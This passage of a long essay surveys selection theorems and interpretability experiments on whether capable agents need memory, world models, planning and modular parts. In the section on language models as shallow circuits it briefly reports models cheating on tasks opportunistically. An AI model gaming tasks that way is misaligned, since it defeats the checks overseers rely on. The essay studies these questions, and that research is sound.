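The agent in Nayebi's bets only predicts. Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that act in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Their agent is in one of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose a good agent must pass through the same state in two of these environments, but no action there is right in both. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must arrive at that state with a different memory in each.

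The proof turns a bound on lost value into a bound on wrong actions. Suppose an agent always reaches a junction where it should go up in one environment and down in the other. Ignoring discounting, a wrong turn lowers the value by at least 0.5, and the agent is within 0.05 of the best possible value in each environment. It can then turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time, so it goes up at least 90% of the time in the first environment and at most 10% of the time in the second. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so the probability of some set of memories must differ by at least 80 percentage points between the environments. Someone who saw only its memory could therefore guess the environment correctly 90% of the time.

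Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a small gridworld. A corridor leads to a junction with one arm going up and one going down, and the agent's goal is the end of one of the arms. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that follows a fixed rule without memory can succeed at most half the time. They trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times. They then trained probes to predict, from each agent's internal activity at the junction, whether the controls were swapped, and decoders to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action.

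| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits | Decoder error | Error from always guessing the commonest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
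| No memory, told the controls | 1.00 | not given | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, told the controls | 0.78 | not given | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The agent without memory did much worse than the 50% it could have reached by always choosing the same arm. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which kept it from settling on an arm at the junction before time ran out. Training also seems to have held back the recurrent networks, since the one that knew the controls succeeded only 78% of the time. The low success rates are therefore weaker evidence for the theorem than the probes, which show that agents with memory almost always kept the information once they had it.

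On the first visit to the junction, however, the probes did no better than chance for any agent that wasn't told the controls, because nothing in the corridor reveals them. None of these agents could meet the theorem's premise either. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each environment, which turns the right way at once. An agent that isn't told the controls has to guess its first turn, so it takes a few extra steps in at least one of the environments. The separation on later visits fits the reasoning behind the theorem, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Nayebi's bets avoid this problem because they compare the agent with the best possible bet given the same history.

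A second theorem explains why the decoders work. If an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of certain one-step goals that test where each action leads, a decoder can recover approximate transition probabilities from that memory. The best decoder for an agent that wasn't told the controls cut the error from 0.46 to 0.17. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because nobody could predict which way the agent would move on a first visit.

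### Facts about tasks

Nayebi's theorems show that an agent must make a distinction only if the tasks test it. If the door almost always opened, a robot that always bet on "open" would have low regret and need no memory. To exclude such cases, he assumes that each answer is the confident choice reasonably often. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent isn't competent at the goals, one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only the policy can't tell which model is true, so the paper certifies a model only for the transitions on which the agent does well.

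As with the original bets, a sceptic could object that the theorems merely restate what the tasks require. Nayebi's bets are about future observations, and anyone who bets well on those observations can predict them. Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), explain predictive states in the same way, saying that someone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows everything about the system's state. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a predictive state as one that merges histories with the same predictions on a core set of tests. The memory theorem adds that a successful agent can't merge many histories that call for opposite confident bets on those tests. The corollary about matching memories is even closer to its premises, since it assumes that both memories contain nothing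 extra and uses low regret to show that nothing is missing.

The objection is mostly right, but it applies equally to the lower bound on sorting that DragonGod cited as a model. Ten items can come in 3,628,800 orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of possibilities, so sorting them takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. That also just states what the task requires, but it saves programmers from looking for a faster method. Nayebi's results are useful in the same way when they give quantities, such as how much an agent can forget at a given level of regret, or rule something out, as with the lamp and the two buttons. Yamin and colleagues' first theorem is harder to dismiss as a restatement, because walking to the end of a corridor doesn't look like a memory test.

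### Beliefs in trained networks

The theorems allow an agent to remember more than its tasks require, so only experiments can show what trained networks keep. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) measured this in recurrent networks trained to estimate the value of actions. During training, the networks' internal states came to carry more information about beliefs relevant to control and less about other beliefs. Low regret does not require a network to discard irrelevant information, so the second trend suggests that training can push a network towards the minimal memory that Nayebi's corollary assumes.

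Language models offer a different test. They can reread the whole text before predicting each word, so the memory theorem implies very little about them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. Linear probes could read the correct belief states from the models' activity. Where a belief state contains more than the probabilities of the next symbol, the probes found that extra information too, so the models were representing more than they needed to predict the next symbol.

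Other experiments trained models on processes with known hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the text depended on a hidden variable with eight values, and a probe recovered a noisy version of an ideal observer's beliefs about that variable from the trained model. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) used two processes that influenced each other, and linear probes accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct beliefs about each process. On their own, these probe results show only that the models contain information about the hidden states.

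## Whether capable behaviour implies agent-like internals

Wentworth hoped to infer from a system's behaviour which working parts it must have, as well as what information it contains. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the foundations of agency, had already asked the general question in 2019 of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

### The agent structure problem

Agent-like behaviour means, roughly, steering the world towards some outcome in a wide range of circumstances. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes agent-like structure only as something that usually involves a search procedure. Most people who work on the question also have in mind a world model and a goal, so that the system searches for actions that its model predicts will achieve the goal.

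Wentworth restated the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof. Suppose a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. The aim is to prove that it very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as systems get larger or selection gets stronger.

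Wentworth uses "search" to mean any part that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan. It need not try out actions one by one. For example, a phone's route planner takes an address and returns a route, which the rest of the phone can use regardless of how the planner found it. The world model should likewise be a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth gives no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which excludes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. He also sets a higher bar for disproof, which has to rule out every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof can use any one of them.

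Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, partly formalised the problem in 2024. Run every policy in every environment of some class for $t$ steps. Keep the policies that fall short of ideal performance by at most $\delta$ and that take at most $n$ bits to describe. Suppose also that some measure of agent structure gives 0 to a lookup table and 1 to an ideal agent. The hope is that every surviving policy $\pi$ satisfies

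$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

where $\epsilon$ becomes small as the test gets longer and the permitted shortfall shrinks. Someone who knew a network's size, its performance and the length of the test could then work out how agent-like it must be inside.

This isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the measure of structure or settled which environments to include. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls it "pre-formal". The choice of environments matters because, if they are all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left-hand wall will always reach the exit without a model or search.

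Dovetail would welcome either answer. If the claim is mostly true, observers could put a lower limit on how agentic a system is without looking inside it. If it is false, some systems perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. Whether they are depends on how they behave in untested situations, because within the tested range they steer the world as effectively as an agent would.

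### Lookup tables and limits on size

The standard counterexample is a table that lists what to do after every possible series of observations. If a system sees one of ten observations at each of twenty steps, the table needs about $1.1\times10^{20}$ rows, one for each possible series of one to twenty observations. With the right entries, the table can reproduce the behaviour of any deterministic agent over those twenty steps, although it contains no model, goal or search.

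Garrabrant did not regard such tables as a direct refutation, because something has to fill in the rows and perhaps only an agent-like process could. He was therefore willing to count agent-like architecture in either the program or its causal history. This keeps the claim consistent with the tables but makes it less useful, because knowing that an optimiser produced a trained network reveals little about whether the network contains a planner.

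The limit $n$ on description length is meant to exclude tables directly. Even at one bit per row, the table above would need about seven million times as much storage as a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters. Each further step makes the table ten times larger, while a program that computes its actions can stay the same length.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes this argument quantitative. A table has to store something for each input and output on which it gives the right answer, although it can replace long strings with short codes. If $k$ input-output pairs contain no repeated strings, the table needs $2k$ different codes, and its length is at least

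$$2k\log_2(2k)$$

bits. For example, 502 pairs need at least 10,011 bits. A program of 10,000 bits that answers 502 such questions correctly must therefore be doing something other than looking up the answers.

The post describes its result as a "very weak" selection theorem. It shows that a short program exploits some regularity, but not which one. Programs can also mix the two methods, as the discussion under the post pointed out. For example, to square the last digit of a number, a program could calculate the digit and then look up its square in a ten-row table. One commenter asked why the difference matters if the answers are the same. The reply was that knowing the method helps predict what happens on new inputs, since a finite table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain.

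Showing that a system isn't a lookup table is far from proving that it is an agent. A short program might consist of rules of thumb, like following the left-hand wall in a maze. One argument that a short, capable program is probably an agent relies on how few short programs there are. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, so very few are as short as a compact agent, and hardly any of those behave like it. If a program is only slightly longer than the agent and performs as well, it is probably a variation on the agent. But this assumes what it needs to prove, that no program of a quite different kind is equally short and performs as well.

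A comment under Wentworth's post describes a rival of this kind. The program starts with a plan and repeatedly samples a few candidate models of the world. Each time, it adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work under each model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out how probable every model is. Yet its memory never contains an overall picture of the world, and someone reading the code would struggle to separate modelling from planning.

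This program generally needs more computation than the agent it imitates. The commenter therefore suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. The commenter's example was a computer that sends out simple robots to collect some resource. At first it makes more of whichever robots collected the most. To speed this up, it records what the robots do, trains a predictor of how well a new design would perform, and searches for designs with good predictions. The computer therefore develops a world model and a search process when efficiency starts to matter. If that holds in general, a theorem will have to limit a program's running time as well as its length, because a limit on length alone would allow the commenter's slow program and a limit on running time alone would allow a long lookup table.

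### Information and use

The world-model theorems don't fill this gap, because an agent need not use the information that an observer can recover from its policy. Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". For example, a patient reader could work out a good deal about how fast a railway's trains run from a printed list of the faster route between every pair of stations. But a passenger who follows the list never uses those speeds, and the list doesn't contain them as separate entries.

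Part of the difficulty is that the coherence theorems, the good regulator theorem and the theorem about causal models represent an agent as a single function from what it sees to what it does. Two programs that compute the same function count as the same agent, so no proof in this setting can distinguish them. Wentworth's theorem about memory implies more about internal structure because it divides the regulator into a memory and a part that acts.

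Proving more about an agent's internal structure requires more assumptions. For example, researchers could model the agent as a network of connected parts and investigate whether low regret forces those parts to mirror the causes at work in the environment. This has been proposed but not yet proved.

Researchers can instead use probes to find information in a trained network's activity, then change that information and observe how the network behaves. If it behaves as though the new information were true, that part of its activity helps cause its behaviour. If its behaviour does not change, the probe may have found a by-product.

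Richens and colleagues doubt both probes and interventions. Researchers choose what a probe looks for and train it on labelled examples, so part of the world model may be in the probe and not in the network. They also suspect that interventions are circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its picture of the world comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This would be a serious problem if researchers assumed that the agent would adapt, but they measure whether it does, and in several language models the effect was close to zero.

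### Plans in a Sokoban player

The most thorough positive case is the network that Bush and colleagues studied, which learned to push boxes onto targets without any built-in model of the game. Its internal state has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Besides the probes for the boxes, a second set predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for its own square and had 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to be computing the plan itself.

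For the interventions, the researchers designed levels in which the player could reach the boxes, or push the last box to its target, by either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added two vectors from the trained probes to the network's internal state. One represented "never" on the squares of the short route, and the other represented the first move of the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the percentage of 200 levels of each type that the network solved by the long route.

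| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the control, random vectors also pushed the network onto the long route fairly often, presumably by disrupting the short one. The 56% success rate is therefore less impressive than it would be if random vectors never worked.

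Bush and colleagues also observed how the network formed its plans. It extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made it stand still for five steps before its first move, its plan became more accurate during the wait. In versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, this extra time began to help it solve more levels at about the stage when probes could read its plans well.

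All this is good evidence of planning, but weaker evidence for the full architecture Wentworth described. The researchers count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They don't require a separate world model for the planner to consult, and in this network the plan and the prediction of where the boxes will go are largely the same. The network's design may also have helped it learn to plan, since it matches the board square by square and runs several rounds of computation before each move. The researchers also found signs of planning in a network playing a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network with a different design, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

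### Boards and orbits

In another well-known test, researchers train a network on lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues found representations of the board inside such networks in 2022. It also reports that Nanda and colleagues showed a year later that a linear probe could read these representations and that altering them had causal effects. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess network looks ahead.

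Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks also rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained networks to predict Othello moves, then fine-tuned them on many small invented tasks whose right answers depended only on the board position. Different series of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that generalises by board position should give the same answer for all of them. It should also usually give different answers for different boards. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

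A trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, lower than the untrained transformer's 0.84. Training made networks of four other designs better at treating identical boards alike but, as with the transformer, worse at telling different boards apart.

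The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. A network fine-tuned to draw the whole board often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board still had the same legal moves as the real one. This fits their training, which rewarded them for predicting moves. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a network with only a small memory would have to keep track of the difference. A transformer can reread the whole game before each prediction and work out the difference when it affects which moves are legal.

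These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A network can compute the board state and use it to pick legal moves, yet still not generalise from it when trained on a new task. Vafa and colleagues test how a network learns, whereas an intervention tests how it produces its current behaviour.

Their experiment on planets is more striking. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated series of planetary positions. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was

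$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. Five samples produced five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so the positions contain little information about that mass. That doesn't explain why the network also got the effect of distance wrong.

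*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code, so neighbouring positions began with unrelated codes. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear map from codes to positions accounted for 86% of the variation, which is too rough for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

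With these changes, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it had access to. Given a long history, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done. Given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's theory. Both methods predict orbits accurately, so the need for accurate prediction could not have determined which one the network learned.

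### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, revives the idea that language models are lookup tables. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly, and was struck that they did not appear to. To explain this, the post proposes that a language model stores an enormous number of small circuits, each able to carry out only a few steps in sequence. The circuits overlap in the same neurons, so a network can hold far more of them than it has neurons. Training has also made the output of one circuit usable as the input of another.

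The argument about size doesn't rule out this theory, because the theory's table has an entry for each kind of problem rather than for each series of observations. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. The supporting evidence is informal. Models often seemed to try one strategy after another without learning much from their failures, and their cheating on tasks seemed opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

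Several commenters accepted the description but not the conclusions. One pointed out that logic gates are shallow too, yet people can combine them into any program. Harmless circuits might therefore together produce harmful behaviour, especially in situations unlike those in training. Another argued that human thoughts also come from fairly crude mechanisms, yet together they achieve impressive things.

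The sharpest dispute was about memory. The author had argued that a model passes only about ten bits from one step to the next, because it has to fit its conclusions into a single token (a word or part of a word). Commenters replied that a model can also read its internal activity from earlier tokens, which carries far more than ten bits. But this information can only move from earlier layers to later ones, so a chain of computation that relies on it is limited to about a hundred steps. Written reasoning removes that limit, and the author conceded that long chains of thought might make the whole argument moot.

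*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) concerns behaviour rather than circuits. It holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. For example, slightly altering the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. The theory needs an independent measure of similarity, since otherwise any success could be taken as evidence of sufficiently similar training data. The theory also doesn't settle what is inside the model, because a system with a real planner could fail at unfamiliar tasks if its world model didn't cover them.

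### Plans in language models

Experiments can test whether a model plans internally, without writing the plan down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that the model have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and that the same representation also shape the words leading up to it. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity is not enough. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model writing the series 0, 2, 4, 6, but continuing that series doesn't require a plan.

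Their simplest test is to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to select the noun first. Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the models' activity down into features that each respond to roughly one concept, and found features for the planned noun. Removing these features made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously done so correctly. Where the models had failed to write "an", making the features five times as strong made it much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. So the plan helped determine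 the choice of "an", though it reached only one word ahead.

Writing rhyming couplets requires a longer plan. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a feature for "rabbit" inside the model that controlled both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in the Qwen-3 models. The larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified the rhyming word in advance, but they seldom adjusted the rest of the line to suit it.

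Ma and Rui show most clearly that probes and interventions can give different results. They studied couplets in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes tried to predict the second line's rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did well, and much better than probes at the first word of the second line. On that evidence, all three models had the rhyme ready before they began the second line.

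The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Much of the effect came from five attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another. When the researchers copied in only what these heads had picked up from the last word of the first line, the rhyme switched in 57% of attempts.

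In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement at the line break had almost no effect, even though the probes had easily detected the rhyme there. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so these models were still getting the rhyme from that word while they wrote the second line.

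## When selection produces separate internal parts

A system is modular if it divides into parts with dense connections inside each part and sparse ones between parts. Wentworth guessed that selection would produce separate parts for modelling the world, holding goals and searching for plans. If it does, someone who wants to inspect an AI system's goals might find them all in one place. Gemma-3-27B shows a far smaller division of labour, in which five attention heads carried much of the information about a rhyme from one line of a couplet to the next.

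Living things are full of modules. In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth points out that pieces of a protein keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and that altering particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Yet simulated evolution usually produces tangled networks that nobody can divide into separate parts. Selection for performance therefore can't be enough by itself to produce modules, and researchers have looked for what else is needed.

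### Measuring modularity

The usual measure, $Q$, compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share expected if the connections were random. For a network with $L$ connections,

$$Q = \sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of connections inside module $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. Researchers look for the division into modules that gives the highest $Q$.

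Suppose a network has six nodes arranged in two triangles, with one connection between the triangles. Six of the seven connections are inside a triangle, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen connection ends, so $Q$ is 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.36. Adding two more connections, so that every node has a partner in the other triangle, lowers $Q$ to 6/9 − 1/2, or 0.17.

Unlike the edges of a simple graph, the connections in a neural network have strengths and signs. Two strong connections from one part to another may cancel out, so that nothing passes between the parts even though $Q$ counts both connections. Measuring shared information instead is also unreliable, because two parts that never communicate will share a lot of information if they receive the same input.

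$Q$ also measures only how sparse the wiring between parts is. People who call a network modular often mean that its parts do different jobs, or that it keeps the information for different tasks distinct, and neither follows from sparse wiring. The two triangles might do the same job. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) describes earlier work in which recurrent networks, trained under limits on distance and communication, developed modular wiring along with neurons that responded to mixtures of variables. Keeping information distinct also doesn't require separate parts, since a single number from 0 to 3 can store the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

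### Goals that share subproblems

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that modules evolve when a goal keeps changing but its subgoals stay the same. They evolved logic circuits to check whether exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true and whether exactly one of $w$ and $z$ is true. When the goal was always for both checks to succeed, evolution typically produced compact, non-modular circuits. Kashtan and Alon then alternated every 20 generations between requiring both checks to succeed and requiring at least one. This typically produced a module for each check and a third that combined the results. The modular circuit they show has eleven logic gates, compared with ten in the non-modular one.

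Biologists call goals modularly varying when the overall problem changes but its subproblems stay the same. The proposed reason these goals favor modular circuits is that such circuits adapt faster, since only the part that combines the subproblem solutions needs to change when the goal switches.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the idea to a system simple enough to solve exactly. The system has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Fitness falls as the squared error grows and, much more slowly, as the sum of the squared weights grows.

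Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The first output's weights, $a$ and $b$, must then satisfy $a+b=1$. The modular choice, $a=1$ and $b=0$, has a squared penalty of 1. Splitting the weight equally has a penalty of 1/2, so a fixed goal leads to a non-modular solution. A second goal, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), requires $a-b=1$, and its lowest-penalty solution is also non-modular, with weights of 1/2 and −1/2. Only the modular choice satisfies both goals, and alternating between them moves the weights to that choice. If the goal then stops changing, the modularity slowly decays.

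The weights in this model follow the slope of the fitness function, as in gradient descent, so the effect doesn't depend on mutation or a population. It doesn't depend on alternating between goals either. Kashtan and colleagues show that very fast switching is equivalent to selecting for average performance on the two goals, which an engineer could do by putting both examples in one training set. The system reaches the modular solution because no other solution fits both examples. If the only solution two goals share is non-modular, the system finds that one, and if they share none, it settles on a poor compromise.

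The simplicity of the system matters here because, with a single layer of weights, enough examples determine every connection. A network with several layers can usually compute the same function with many different sets of connections, so data that determine the function don't determine the connections.

In 2022 a team mentored by Wentworth at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in alignment research, looked for selection theorems for modularity. It first repeated another of Kashtan and Alon's experiments, in which small neural networks evolve to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. The goal alternates between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side. The team got non-modular networks whether the goal was fixed or alternating, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method didn't make them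 modular.

The replication was not exact, and the team had not yet tried the logic circuits, but an effect general enough to explain modularity in nature should still appear after small changes in method. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* also notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network.

The team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours non-modular networks that handle that particular switch well. A modular network adapts better to new changes. The team therefore proposed drawing goals at random, without repeats, from a large set that shares the same subproblems. It also acknowledged that its search method might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

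A reader tried a version of the proposal on networks trained to read pairs of handwritten digits. Some networks learned to predict the sum $x+y$, while others learned to predict $ax+by$ as $a$ and $b$ changed during training. The reader swapped one digit and measured how much the activity inside the network changed, relative to its size. The average was 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the changing one. This suggests that changing goals kept the digits somewhat more separate, but the result is based on about four runs of each kind, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

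The team's early posts offered conjectures and experiments but no theorem. One conjecture was that modular solutions lie on the broad optima that interested Wentworth, and the team's tests on the eight-pixel task seemed to support it.

Modules may evolve even when goals stay fixed. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that this happens when one set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones, because separate parts keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Similarly, a language model has to handle grammar, arithmetic and code with one set of parameters.

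### Costly connections

Connections in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested whether these drawbacks produce modules even when the goal never changes. They used the eight-pixel task and required a pattern on both sides. One set of runs selected for performance alone, while the other also favoured networks with shorter connections. Connection length counted in only a quarter of the comparisons in that second set, because performance matters more to an organism. Each set had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

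| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| A node that perfectly solves each half | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when either side is enough | 65 | 3 |

In this task, connecting a node that classifies the left half to pixels on the right adds connection cost without improving accuracy. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, which explains why selection for accuracy alone doesn't favour modules. But the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular.

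Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not, so a tendency to lose connections was not enough without selection against them. The penalty also raised $Q$, though by less, on a task that depends on all eight pixels together. That task has no separate halves to assign to different modules, so a high $Q$ is poor evidence that parts specialise. The table's rows on inputs and nodes are better evidence.

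Penalising connections can produce modules under reinforcement learning too. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), raising the penalty in networks that navigate simple environments produced isolated modules for horizontal and vertical movement. Raising it further made the networks use only information about the goal, and beyond a certain point their performance collapsed.

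### An exact condition for specialised neurons

Penalising activity can also separate variables. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) prove exactly when this happens in a simple network that encodes several variables and reconstructs them perfectly. The neurons' activity can't be negative, and the network minimises energy, measured by the squares of its activities and weights. The network is "modular" if each neuron responds to at most one variable.

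Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, so two such neurons use $1^2+1^2=2$ units of energy on their baselines. If both variables can be −1 at once, a mixed neuron that encodes their sum needs a baseline of 2, which uses 4 units, so separate neurons use less energy. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1, which uses 1 unit, so mixing uses less energy. The rest of the activity energy is the same either way.

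Whether the best network is modular therefore depends on which extremes occur together, not on whether the variables are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single extreme point switched the best network from modular to mixed. They also trained nonlinear networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in the region it was. Under the same constraints, neurons specialised in one question or the other as long as every combination of answers could occur. Without the constraints, the neurons stayed mixed.

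This is a selection theorem about internal organisation, and its conclusion depends on penalising energy use as well as requiring good performance. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) distinguishes this penalty from one on long wires. Penalising energy use while keeping activity non-negative makes each neuron represent a single variable, whereas penalising long wires places neurons with similar responses close together.

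### Nayebi's corollary

Nayebi derives a form of modularity from performance alone. His corollary divides an agent's tests into blocks, such as bets about a door and bets about a lamp. Let $p_i$ be the share of tests in block $i$ and $\bar\delta$ the agent's average regret. Let $q_i$ be the probability, within that block, that the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

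$$q_i \le \frac{\bar\delta}{p_i}\cdot\frac{1+2\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

This is the memory theorem applied to one block at a time, since regret on a block can't exceed the overall regret divided by the block's share of the tests. With an overall regret of 3% and odds of at least 80 to 20, an agent can make such a merger at most 16% of the time on a block that makes up half of its tests. For a block that makes up a twentieth of them, the formula gives 160%, so it sets no limit.

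Even with zero regret, the corollary doesn't require separate parts. Let $D$ be 1 if the door is loose and 0 if it is stiff, and let $M$ be 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. A robot could store these as the two numbers

$$(D+M,\; D-M)$$

Each number depends on both facts, so damaging either number would affect bets about both the door and the lamp. But together the numbers determine both facts exactly, so the robot can win every bet that depends on them. Reversibly scrambling any well-organised memory leaves the agent just as competent.

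The blocks also don't have to concern different things. If someone split the door tests at random into two blocks, the corollary would apply to both. Nayebi calls the result "informational modularity", which is fair if it means only that memory keeps the distinctions each block tests. But his discussion also lists "modular specialization" among the regularities to expect in capable systems, and the corollary doesn't support that expectation.

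Penalizing energy use could lead selection to produce separate parts. If the robot's neurons met the conditions of Dorrell and colleagues' theorem, and all four combinations of door and lamp states occurred, the most energy-efficient memory would use different neurons for the door and the lamp.

### Parts in trained networks

Early studies of trained networks grouped neurons by the strength of their connections and reported some modular structure. Daniel Filan, who worked on several of these studies, later said that when the researchers repeated the experiments with a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce. The result can therefore depend on the measure, which is a reason to prefer experiments that test what the parts do.

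*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The researchers rearranged it into ordinary layers, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to copy the picture.

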